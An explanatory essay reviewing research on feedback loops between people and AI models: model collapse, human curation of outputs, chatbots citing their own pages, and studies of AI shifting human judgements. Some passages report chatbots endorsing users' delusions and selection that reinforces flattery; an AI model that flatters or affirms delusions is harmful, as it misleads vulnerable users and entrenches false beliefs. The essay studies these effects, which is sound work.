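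The drawback of an old archive is that it contains nothing about later events. A model trained only on text from before 2022 couldn't learn how a road charge introduced in 2025 affected traffic. The developer could add measurements from traffic sensors, but the arguments about whether the charge was fair would come from people who may have discussed it with a chatbot.

### Influence that leaves nothing to detect

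The resident who adopted the chatbot's framing wrote her comment herself. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested a similar case by separating the source of a text's ideas from the source of its prose. When AI supplied the ideas and a human wrote the prose, Pangram 4.1 correctly classified the prose as human in 96.0 percent of texts, compared with 99.9 percent when the ideas were also human.

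The detector's task was to judge the prose, and it made few mistakes. But a filter based on it would keep almost all the texts whose ideas came from AI. The resident's comment would be even harder to catch, since she took only an emphasis on fairness from the chatbot and may have supplied every other idea herself. A provenance record wouldn't catch it either, because it would correctly show that she typed each word.

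## What happens to models trained on AI-shaped text

Filters leave some AI-shaped text in the training data, so later models will learn from it. The best-known risk is model collapse, in which successive generations of models trained on model output get worse, usually losing rare content first. Whether this happens depends largely on whether developers keep older human text and whether the errors in AI text are random or all in the same direction.

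### How copying a copy loses variety

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) explains the mechanism with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and then reweights it to match the results. There is a 16 percent chance that no 2 comes up, in which case the new die can never roll one. There is a 73 percent chance that at least one of the six numbers is missing. Repeating the process can remove more numbers but never brings one back.

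Something similar happens to the spread of opinions. Suppose opinions on a road charge follow a bell curve. A model estimates the curve's average and variance from 100 opinions and generates 100 new ones, from which the next model learns. The 100 opinions lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the simplest formula for variance, which divides by 100, gives a figure that is 1 percent too low on average. After 100 generations, the share of the variance left is on average

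0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent.

Dividing by 99 instead removes this bias. The average variance over many repetitions then stays constant, but only because the variance becomes very large in a few of them. In a typical repetition, about 36 percent of the original variance is left. Average opinion also drifts, because each generation's estimate is off by a random amount. Copying can therefore reduce diversity and shift average opinion even if no model is biased.

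If each generation of a model learned from a million samples of the previous one's output, 100 generations would remove only 0.01 percent of the variance. But a view that appears on one page in a million has more than a one in three chance of being absent from the next million pages, while a view on one page in a thousand is practically certain to survive. Language models generalise from what they read, so they don't lose content as cleanly as simple resampling would. They also never fit their training data perfectly, which adds errors.

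This research usually starts from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. In an earlier version of the paper, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on model output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues recount the results in *Position* (2025). Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose at first and then settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level. Later generations mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

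### What changes when developers keep old data

In the simplest collapse experiments, each model learns only from the previous model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because developers usually add to their data. Meta, for instance, used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for Llama 3.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing old training data with adding to it. The researchers trained small language models on a collection of children's stories and had each model generate a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, later models predicted the original kind of story less well. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, prediction stayed the same or improved. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment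 tested whether models can preserve a starting collection of AI text rather than human writing.

The researchers also proved a limit on the error for linear models, which fit straight-line relationships. If each new batch is as large as the original data, the batch for generation *i* makes up 1/*i* of everything collected so far. Its random error therefore adds only about 1/*i*² to the squared error, and

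1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds 1.65. The table sets the first model's squared error at 1.

| What each new model learns from | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's output | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| Only the last model's output, but a larger batch each time | 2.9 | 5.2 | No limit |
| All earlier data plus the last model's output | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

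After 100 generations, only 1 percent of the accumulated data is original, yet the error has hardly grown since the tenth.

Keeping old data protects rare content less well than common content. In a test on pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when the researchers kept all the data. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

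Old data is also weaker protection against a slant. Suppose each model's output leans 1 point further in one direction than its training data. If developers discard old data, the training data leans 99 points by the hundredth model. If they keep everything, it leans 1.9 points by the tenth model and 4.2 by the hundredth. The lean grows far more slowly, but it never stops growing, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no limit.

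Fresh human writing would limit the lean. If half of every new batch came from people AI hadn't influenced, the lean would never exceed 1 point. But in the belief loop, the people writing the new text may have absorbed part of the lean from earlier models.

### When a small share of AI text does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic result by assuming that the errors in the AI text are consistent. They gave a model an ever larger training set in which a fixed share *p* was synthetic and followed a different pattern from the real data. As the training set grows, the squared error caused by the synthetic data approaches

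*p*² × the squared gap between the two patterns.

With purely real data the error would keep falling, but here it stops at this floor. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and say it can occur even when only 1 percent of the data is synthetic. At 1 percent, though, the floor is only a ten-thousandth of the squared gap, which is far too small to make the model useless.

If a share *p* of the training data is synthetic, the model's opinions move *p* of the way toward the synthetic text's position. When that text leans 10 points, the model leans 0.1 points if *p* is 1 percent and 2.4 points if *p* is 24 percent. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI wrote or edited text on 24 percent of web pages. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't reduce the lean, and giving the synthetic data less weight would remove it only if the weight fell almost to zero.

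Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, point out that this setting has no successive generations. The bad data comes from a fixed source, whereas a model in a chain inherits its predecessor's errors. They studied chains in which each generation adds *n* samples and the next model picks whatever settings make all the data so far most probable. Under certain conditions, the distance from the true settings is, with high probability, at most a constant times

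√(log(4*d*/*δ*) / *n*),

where *d* is the number of settings and *δ* is the probability that the bound fails. The number of generations doesn't appear, so the models stay accurate even as the share of real data approaches zero. However, *n* has to grow slowly with the length of the chain.

The conditions require, among other things, that small changes in a model's settings change its probabilities smoothly. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately. They also constructed cases that don't meet them, in which the first model is excellent but the second may already be bad, even though all the original data is kept. Their proof also assumes that some choice of settings would reproduce the truth exactly, so it doesn't cover models with a built-in slant.

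| Researchers | Older data | Errors in the AI text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Discarded | Random, then inherited | Variety shrinks and the average wanders |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Kept | Random, then inherited | Error levels off |
| Barzilai and Shamir | Kept | Random, then inherited | Error stays small under smoothness conditions, but can otherwise grow quickly |
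| Dohmatob and colleagues | Real data kept at a fixed share | Consistent | More data stops helping |

### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three are based on average error, which must rise sharply, rise at all, or rise without limit. In the other five, collapse means that output loses variety, that distinct kinds of content vanish or blur together, that rare content disappears, that the model produces things unlike any real data, or that extra data stops helping as much as it should.

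Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. In it, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because it had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can avoid the most catastrophic forms of model collapse by continuing what they already do, but they take the loss of rare content seriously. Schaeffer also worked on the experiments with accumulated data, so the two papers aren't fully independent. For the belief loop, the loss of rare content matters more than a general breakdown. Developers would notice if a model wrote nonsense and could decline to release it, but they might not notice if a model stopped mentioning an unusual argument about road charges.

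### When people choose which output survives

AI output rarely goes straight back into training. A user may ask for four pictures and post one, and raters choose between answers. Researchers often assume that a person chooses answer A over answer B with probability

*e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B)),

where *r* measures how much people like an answer. If A scores one point higher than B, people choose it 73 percent of the time.

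Suppose a model gives two answers, A and B, equally often, and people usually prefer A. They see two of the model's responses at a time and keep one, and the next model learns only from the responses they kept. The share of A then rises from 50 to 62 percent in one round, 93 percent in five and more than 99 percent in ten. By that point the model would almost never give B, although people choosing between the two would still pick B more than a quarter of the time. If half the training data in each round were real text in which the two answers remained equally common, A would settle at 61 percent.

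*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes earlier work by Ferbach and colleagues, which proved that this kind of selection aligns a single model's output with people's preferences. It corrects errors if people prefer true answers, but it reinforces flattery just as effectively if they prefer to be flattered. Careless or hostile selection can disrupt the process.

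More selection can also backfire when models learn from each other. Zhang and colleagues studied two linked models, such as one that draws pictures from captions and one that writes captions for pictures. If people select more of the picture model's output, its pictures change. The caption model then learns from those pictures, and its captions become training data for the picture model. This indirect effect can strengthen, weaken or reverse the benefit of selection. For example, people might choose striking pictures that lead to odd captions, and the picture model might then handle ordinary requests less well. In their experiments, more selection didn't always give people more of what they preferred. The two models stabilize if each learns from enough real data in every round, but the stable result may suit users less well.

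Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) also proved, in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, that models in a network become more alike when they learn from each other's output. Suppose one model's human data puts average opinion at 0 and a rival's puts it at 100. If each takes a quarter of its training data from the other, they settle at 20 and 80. The average stays at 50, but the gap shrinks from 100 points to 60. Competition between companies therefore preserves less variety than their separate sources of human data would suggest.

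User feedback can also change who supplies the data. If a model serves one group badly, its members may use it less, which leaves less data from them for training the next version. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated this feedback on three tasks because companies' records of real users weren't available. The loop increased preference bias, a leaning toward some outputs over others, but decreased disparate bias, which concerns unequal results between groups. A test for only one of these biases would therefore give a misleading picture. The researchers reduced the bias by scoring several outputs and rejecting those with low scores. This is another form of selection, so its results depend on the scoring criteria.

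### Checking synthetic data against the world

Verification means testing synthetic data against something other than people's approval. Barzilai and Shamir cite three papers showing that even minimal feedback based on the truth can greatly reduce the risk of model collapse.

Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are right, and a checker passes 95 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 57 right and 4 wrong ones pass, so about 93 percent of the new training data is correct. If a rater instead approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, the data stays 60 percent correct, however many answers she rejects.

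Verification works well for code and mathematics because a developer can run a program or check a formal proof. It can also catch a wrong figure in a comment about the road charge. But there is no test for whether the comment should begin with fairness or clean air, so verified data could be highly accurate and still spread one framing.

### When a chatbot finds its own pages

Variety can also disappear without retraining. Druck and Smith, of the company Graphite Growth, studied chatbots that search the web and find pages based on their own earlier answers. They ran 1,528 simulations with 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 79.6 percent of the simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time.

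In one experiment, researchers gave a model real web pages and had it answer a question ten times. They then had a model expand some of the answers into articles without changing the content, and used those articles as sources for the next round. In one version, the new articles replaced all the original pages at once. In another, they replaced one page per round, and in a third, they were added to a growing collection that the model searched.

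When asked who the best streamers on Twitch are, GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different answers. After five rounds of replacing one page at a time, all ten answers named exactly the same streamers. The streamer xQc had gone from appearing in half the answers to appearing in all of them, while Ninja, whom the model had often mentioned, had disappeared. Different streamers remained when the researchers repeated the simulation, so chance decided much of the outcome.

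Small samples explain part of the effect, since a chatbot may rely on ten pages while training uses billions. But a single page based on the model's own answer was sometimes enough to start the collapse. The models cited such pages more often than the original pages, including AI-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Answers didn't collapse when no such pages were added.

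The simulations probably exaggerate how fast this would happen on the real web. In two of the three versions, the chatbot always received the new pages, whereas a real page may never rank high enough for a search tool to find it. No one else published anything in the meantime, and the articles repeated the answers faithfully. The researchers also chose questions without a single correct answer. For a factual question, ten identical answers may just mean the model is right.

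Still, retrieval could narrow answers much faster than training, since each round takes only as long as publishing a page and having a search engine index it. The narrowing should also be easier to reverse, because answers could become varied again if the search tool stopped returning pages the model wrote.

### Text about the people who use AI

Developers, journalists and researchers publish many descriptions of how people use AI, and later models may learn from them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model treats its users. They had a model write matched sets of news articles, research papers and forum threads about the same 1,625 situations, changing only the motive attributed to most users. They then trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on each set.

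A copy trained on stories of exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other copies. In a trust game, each model had $10 and could send some of it to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could return part of it. The distrustful copies sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others but $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so they weren't simply less willing to give money away.

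The copies also played a game in which five AI agents shared a limited resource. When one distrustful copy played with four ordinary models, all 15 groups exhausted the resource early. When the copy had instead been trained on stories of helpful users, 14 of 15 groups survived. Most of the main results also appeared in a second model, OLMo. One exception was that distrustful OLMo didn't expect a smaller return from strangers, though it still sent them less money.

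The researchers added the documents after the models' main training, and the documents described users more consistently than real training data does, which contains many conflicting accounts. However, the models' stated beliefs about users shifted even when descriptions of exploitative users made up only 1 percent of the training text.

This could create a loop even if none of the text is AI-written. Reports of misuse could make the next model more suspicious, and users might respond by hiding their purposes or trying to trick it, which would lead to more reports. Kumar and colleagues tested only how the reports affect the model, not how people respond to it.

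### Why models keep getting better at prediction

If AI-shaped text were causing a general decline, newer models should predict real text less well or at least stop improving. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, it is the average of

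−ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token).

If a model reads "I really like" and gives the next word, "chocolate", a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the score. At a probability of 0.25, it would add 1.39, so lower scores are better.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. This means the typical probability of the correct next token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have also improved over time.

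These gains are strong evidence against a general collapse so far, but they don't show that AI-shaped text is harmless. Developers have also used more computing power and better methods, which could offset some damage from the data. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's jump reflects two years of accumulated research and a delayed increase in scale. Without an otherwise identical model trained without AI-shaped text, nobody can say how much better the results might have been.

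In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given test performance by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better model designs. Better collection and filtering more than made up for any harm from AI text in the newer datasets.

Code is an unusual kind of text, and developers have put more of it into training. Ivanov tested the base versions of 19 open models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* and found that those that predicted code well also tended to predict web text well. The focus on code may therefore not matter much, although OpenAI's models could differ. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes other problems, including OpenAI's small sample and a change in how its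 models split text into tokens. If AI wrote part of the test code, newer models might also score better partly because they resemble the AI that wrote it.

Even a perfect record on ordinary web text would be weak evidence that a model preserves diversity of opinion. Suppose people who describe a road charge call it "unfair" 70 percent of the time, "fair" 25 percent and "illegal" 5 percent. A model that matches these shares has a log-perplexity of 0.746 on that word. If a later model gives the three words probabilities of 75, 24 and 1 percent, the rarest view loses most of its share, but log-perplexity rises only to 0.788. If one token in a thousand is a choice like this, the overall average rises by 0.00004, which OpenAI's recent rate of improvement would offset in less than three hours.

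As Kaplan points out, the measure also reflects only pretraining, not the later stage that teaches a model how to behave as an assistant. A model could learn all three views of the charge in pretraining and still give every user the same one because raters preferred it.

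## Whether the whole loop has been observed

One full cycle of the belief loop has three steps. People's views change a model, that model changes other people's views, and the changed views then change a later model. The persuasion experiments tested only the second step, and most research on model collapse leaves people out. A few studies cover more than one step, but nobody appears to have followed real people and a retrained model through all three.

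| Study | People change a model | The model changes people | Changed people change a later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory task with faces | Yes, through training | Yes | Not tested |
| Simulation with 100 agents | Simulated, without training | Simulated | Simulated, without training |
| Political sorting | Yes, through training on artificial feedback | Simulated users switch models | Simulated |
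| Chat logs of 19 people | Within a conversation, without training | Probably | Within a conversation, without training |
| Public ChatGPT logs | Assumed | Inferred from topics | Assumed |

### How a slight bias grew in the laboratory

The laboratory task comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which the psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Their experiments involved 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" slightly more than half the time.

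Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it exaggerated the bias. Then 50 new people did the task, first alone and later with the model. In each of 300 trials with the model, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. The table counts only the answers they gave before seeing the model's.

| Who judged the faces | Answered "more sad" |
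|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Model trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New people, alone | 49.9% |
| New people, average over the trials with the model | 56.3% |
| New people, last 50 trials with the model | 61.4% |

By the end, the new people had moved about three quarters of the way from their starting point to the model's position. That is a weight of about 0.75, far higher than the 0.16 in the conspiracy dialogues, probably because people who see 12 faces for half a second have little evidence of their own and no reason to defend their first impression.

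The model exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were unreliable. If the answers were random except that 53 percent were "more sad", a model that also answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time would match 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2 percent of them, but one that always answered "more sad" would match 53 percent. When Glickman and Sharot trained a model on answers like these, it answered "more sad" for every group. When they trained one on correct answers with the same 3-point bias added, its bias stayed at 3 points.

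A language model that repeats views in proportion to how common they are would exaggerate less than the model in this experiment. Training it to give the answer most people prefer would make it more like that model.

### Human partners and accurate algorithms

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the model. This second group studied the first group's answers and then called 54.8 percent of new sets of faces sad, not significantly more than the first group had. Another 50 people then saw the second group's answers and changed their minds in 11 percent of disagreements, compared with 33 percent for people who saw the AI's answers. These 50 people did not become measurably more biased.

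In two further versions, participants received false information about their partner. By the end, people who worked with the AI but thought it was human answered "more sad" 55.3 percent of the time, compared with 54.6 percent for people who worked with human answers but thought they came from an AI. The AI's stronger bias and people's greater deference to AI both seem to have contributed to the full effect.

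Another experiment tested whether people also learn from an accurate algorithm. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. They worked with an algorithm that was always correct, one that guessed about 25 percentage points too high, and one that made random errors. Again, they gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's.

With the biased algorithm, people's average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In follow-up experiments, people used only one algorithm and used it for longer. The overestimate then reached 5.0 points, and the improvement reached 3.6. People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

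These results support the view that AI can correct human error, but only for the link from AI to people. The researchers had programmed the right answers into the accurate algorithm. A model that learned from people would have to become more accurate than those people before it could correct their errors.

The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced White men 85 percent of the time. Participants were asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces. They picked a White man in 32.4 percent of trials before seeing such pictures and 38.2 percent afterwards, which closed about a ninth of the gap to the generator's figure. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. Glickman and Sharot didn't measure how long any of these effects last.

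They also never trained a second model on the answers of people who had worked with the first. The first model's bias was about five times as large as that of the people it learned from (15.3 points from an even split, compared with 3.1). The people who worked with that model ended with a bias of 11.4 points, and if a second model exaggerated this by the same factor, it would call every group sad. But the second model might exaggerate less, and a developer would probably also have answers from people who had never used the first one. In the experiment, people who worked alone lost most of their bias with practice.

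### More rounds with a model that doesn't learn

Other experiments ran for more rounds but kept the same model throughout, so they tested the social loop. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) studied stories that developed over many rounds in networks of people, AI agents or both. In the AI-only networks, the stories were the most varied at first but gradually became more alike. In the mixed networks, variety increased and ended up higher than in the human-only or AI-only networks.

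In preliminary results from *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), mixed networks ended with the least polarization of opinions and the most agreement between neighbours. Adding AI to a network may therefore increase the variety of its stories while bringing its opinions closer together. The wording of the AI agents' instructions also seemed to affect how polarized the agents became.

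Brinkmann and colleagues followed five generations of players, but their machines played only in the first generation and never learned from people. None of these experiments can show whether retraining would have strengthened or reversed the changes.

### One hundred simulated people and one authority

To illustrate their lock-in theorem, Qiu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people. Each agent had an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In every round, another copy of GPT-4.1 Nano read all 100 opinions and wrote a statement combining them. The agents treated this copy as an expert and revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it.

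A stronger model then scored the opinions from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the agents converged on a score near 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether people would remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, as a failure because she had not retired earlier. The agents began in two opposing camps with an average score near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all scored near 0.9.

Double counting doesn't easily explain that result. If the authority had just averaged the opinions, the agents would have converged near 0.5, however confident they became. GPT-4.1 Nano may have had its own leaning on each topic, which would have influenced both the authority and the agents. Running the simulation with an authority that never read the agents' opinions would show how much of the shift came from feedback.

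The authority also read the opinions instead of training on them, and the agents received no new evidence about the topics. The simulation therefore shows that copies of one language model can move each other to an extreme position through conversation. People start with more varied views and can learn from events outside the conversation.

### When people choose models by political party

Qiu and colleagues' agents could consult only one authority. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, published in September 2026, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues asked what would happen if people could choose between several models, each learning from its own users.

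The researchers started from an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose between AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. In a later task that paid participants for accuracy, the gap between the parties was 19.9 percentage points. People returned 71 percent of the time to a model they had previously preferred.

Törnberg and colleagues then trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback based on opinion surveys. One copy learned from an audience of 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They tested the copies on 160 new questions that divide the parties. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 41 percent of the questions differently, compared with 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12 percent for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the average difference was in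 the expected political direction.

The artificial users were much more predictable than real ones, because each always preferred the answer with the most support in their party. With weaker training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral disagreed on only 3 to 4 percent of questions. In a single run with a smaller version of Qwen, disagreement fell from 31.9 percent when the copies had separate audiences to 3.8 percent when both learned from the whole population.

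The last step was a simulation with 5,000 users and four models that started slightly different. Users chose models partly by political fit, and each model moved toward its own users' views while another force pulled it back toward a common baseline. To see why a gap might grow, suppose two models start 2 points apart and users sort themselves until the two audiences are 6 points apart. If each model adopts half of its audience's leaning, the models end up 3 points apart and attract audiences that are even further apart. If each adopts only a quarter, the gap shrinks to 1.5 points and keeps shrinking.

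The simulated models either drifted apart or stayed close, depending on how much people were assumed to care about political differences between models. The human data don't show which assumption is more realistic. A 10-point gap between the parties in which model they choose could mean that people care a lot about small political differences, or that they care less but see larger ones.

Nobody has tested whether people would notice the differences this training produces and choose models because of them. The simulated people also change which model they use, not what they believe, so the simulation can show how a population might end up with rival sources of information, but not whether those sources would make its opinions more extreme.

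The two simulations had opposite outcomes partly because of who supplied the feedback. An authority that learns from everyone can bring people together, while models that learn only from their own users can diverge from each other. Törnberg and colleagues found that the models mostly stopped diverging when they learned from shared feedback, even if users still chose models by party.

### Conversations in which delusions persisted

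*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Mehta, Moore and colleagues, analyses 390,447 messages from 19 people's real conversations with chatbots. Many of these people belonged to a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. An AI labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, such as the belief that the user had made the chatbot conscious. It labelled 15 percent of the people's messages and 29 percent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

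In the statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with each turn. The table gives the effect in log-odds, a scale on which adding 0.69 doubles the odds that a message is delusional.

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
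| Person on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

After about two turns, the chatbot influences the person more than the person influences the chatbot. The chatbot's influence on itself accumulates most because it lasts longer and delusional messages follow each other closely. If the chatbot's earlier messages sustain the delusion, starting a new conversation might help, as long as the chatbot doesn't remember the old one.

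A model with influence in both directions fits the data better, but that doesn't prove cause and effect. The labelling AI missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. A user might hint at a delusion in a message that the labelling AI misses. If the chatbot picked up the hint and the user then stated the delusion openly, the chatbot would appear to have introduced an idea that was the user's own. An experiment could separate these explanations, but deliberately encouraging delusions would be unethical.

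Unlike the laboratory task, these conversations went back and forth many times. But the chatbots responded to what was already in the conversation, and no developer retrained them between messages. Researchers also can't tell from the logs of 19 selected people whether one person's delusion spreads to others through later models.

### A search for the loop in WildChat

Qiu and colleagues made the most direct search for the training loop in real use. They searched 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users for a loss of diversity when new versions of the models arrived. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected the data by offering people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record their conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) gives the collection period as 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024.

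They had an AI extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. Their main measure is

1 − log(average of *T*/*S*) / log(*T*),

where *T* is the size of the whole tree and *S* is the size of the smallest branch that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, if that branch always contains 1,000, diversity is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Unrelated concepts give a score of 1 and identical ones give 0. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

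This measures what people write about more than what they think. One user may ask for help defending a congestion charge and another for help attacking it, but both mention the same concept. Diversity could therefore fall without anyone changing their mind, or stay the same while everyone adopted one opinion.

To find effects of new versions, Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design, which tests whether a trend changes direction or speed at a particular moment. With straight lines, and with time *t* counted from the day of the switch, it would be

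diversity before the switch = *a* + *b* × *t*

diversity after the switch = *a* + (*b* + *k*) × *t*.

If diversity had been falling by 0.01 a month and then fell by 0.03 a month, *k* would be −0.02. The argument is that most other influences, such as the growing number of users, change gradually and wouldn't produce a sudden bend. Qiu and colleagues fitted curves instead of straight lines, but the reasoning is the same.

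On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. The results were most consistent for GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613, where the change was significant on all six measures. For GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125, it was significant on only two, and one of the other four pointed toward more diversity.

The overall trends were also mixed. On the main measure, diversity fell in GPT-4 conversations over the year but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have discovered more uses for the models. When diversity is rising, a downward bend in the trend can simply mean that it grew more slowly.

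They then followed the most active 1 percent of users to check whether a change in who was visiting explained the results. In all six regressions, new versions were associated with lower diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant, with *p*-values of 0.035 and 0.030. The main measure had a *p*-value of 0.07. Neither significant result would have passed the strictest common correction for running six tests, which requires a *p*-value below about 0.008.

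It is also uncertain who these users were. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analysed a later and larger edition of WildChat, notes that the data identify users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. People who share an address may look like one user, and someone whose address changes may look like several. The paper therefore treats its results about individual WildChat users with caution.

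### Whether the new versions had learned anything new

Even a clear bend would show only that a new version had affected people. Showing the training loop would also require evidence that the version had learned from people whom earlier models had influenced. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service models* lists how recent each version's training data was.

| New version | Data up to | Previous version's data up to |
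|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | September 2021 | September 2021 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125 | September 2021 | September 2021 |
| GPT-4 0125-preview | December 2023 | April 2023 |

OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613* gives the same September 2021 training cutoff for the version of 0613 that accepts longer texts. The data for both GPT-3.5 updates therefore ended more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so the most consistent bend in the WildChat data can't be due to training on what ChatGPT's users wrote online.

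OpenAI could still have trained these versions on newer preference data, which such dates may not cover. Qiu and colleagues include this kind of training in their hypothesis but don't show that either update used it, or that the raters had become more alike.

The models' capabilities also changed. According to Microsoft, GPT-4 0125-preview was less likely to leave a task unfinished and might write more than the previous version. GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125 accepted about four times as much text as the standard 0613 version, and OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* says it was better at producing requested formats. If people started using a more reliable model for more of their routine work, the mix of subjects could narrow without any change in their views.

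The users may have changed too. Version 0613 came out in June, when many students finish their courses. If students stopped asking essay questions on the site within a few weeks, the trend in moral and political topics could bend at about the same time. The regressions on individual users partly address this problem, but they cover a small group of heavy users and give weaker results. In Ibrahim and Zaki's analysis of Reddit, arbitrary dates often produced effects as large as the published ones, which is another reason to compare the bends with those on days when no version changed.

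Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why diversity dropped. WildChat comes closest to showing a whole population, but of the versions tested, only 0125-preview could have learned from web text written after ChatGPT's release. The switch from the first GPT-4 to 1106-preview would have been more informative, because it added 19 months of text, including the first from after the release. Qiu and colleagues couldn't test it, apparently because it fell around a four-month gap in WildChat's GPT-4 data.
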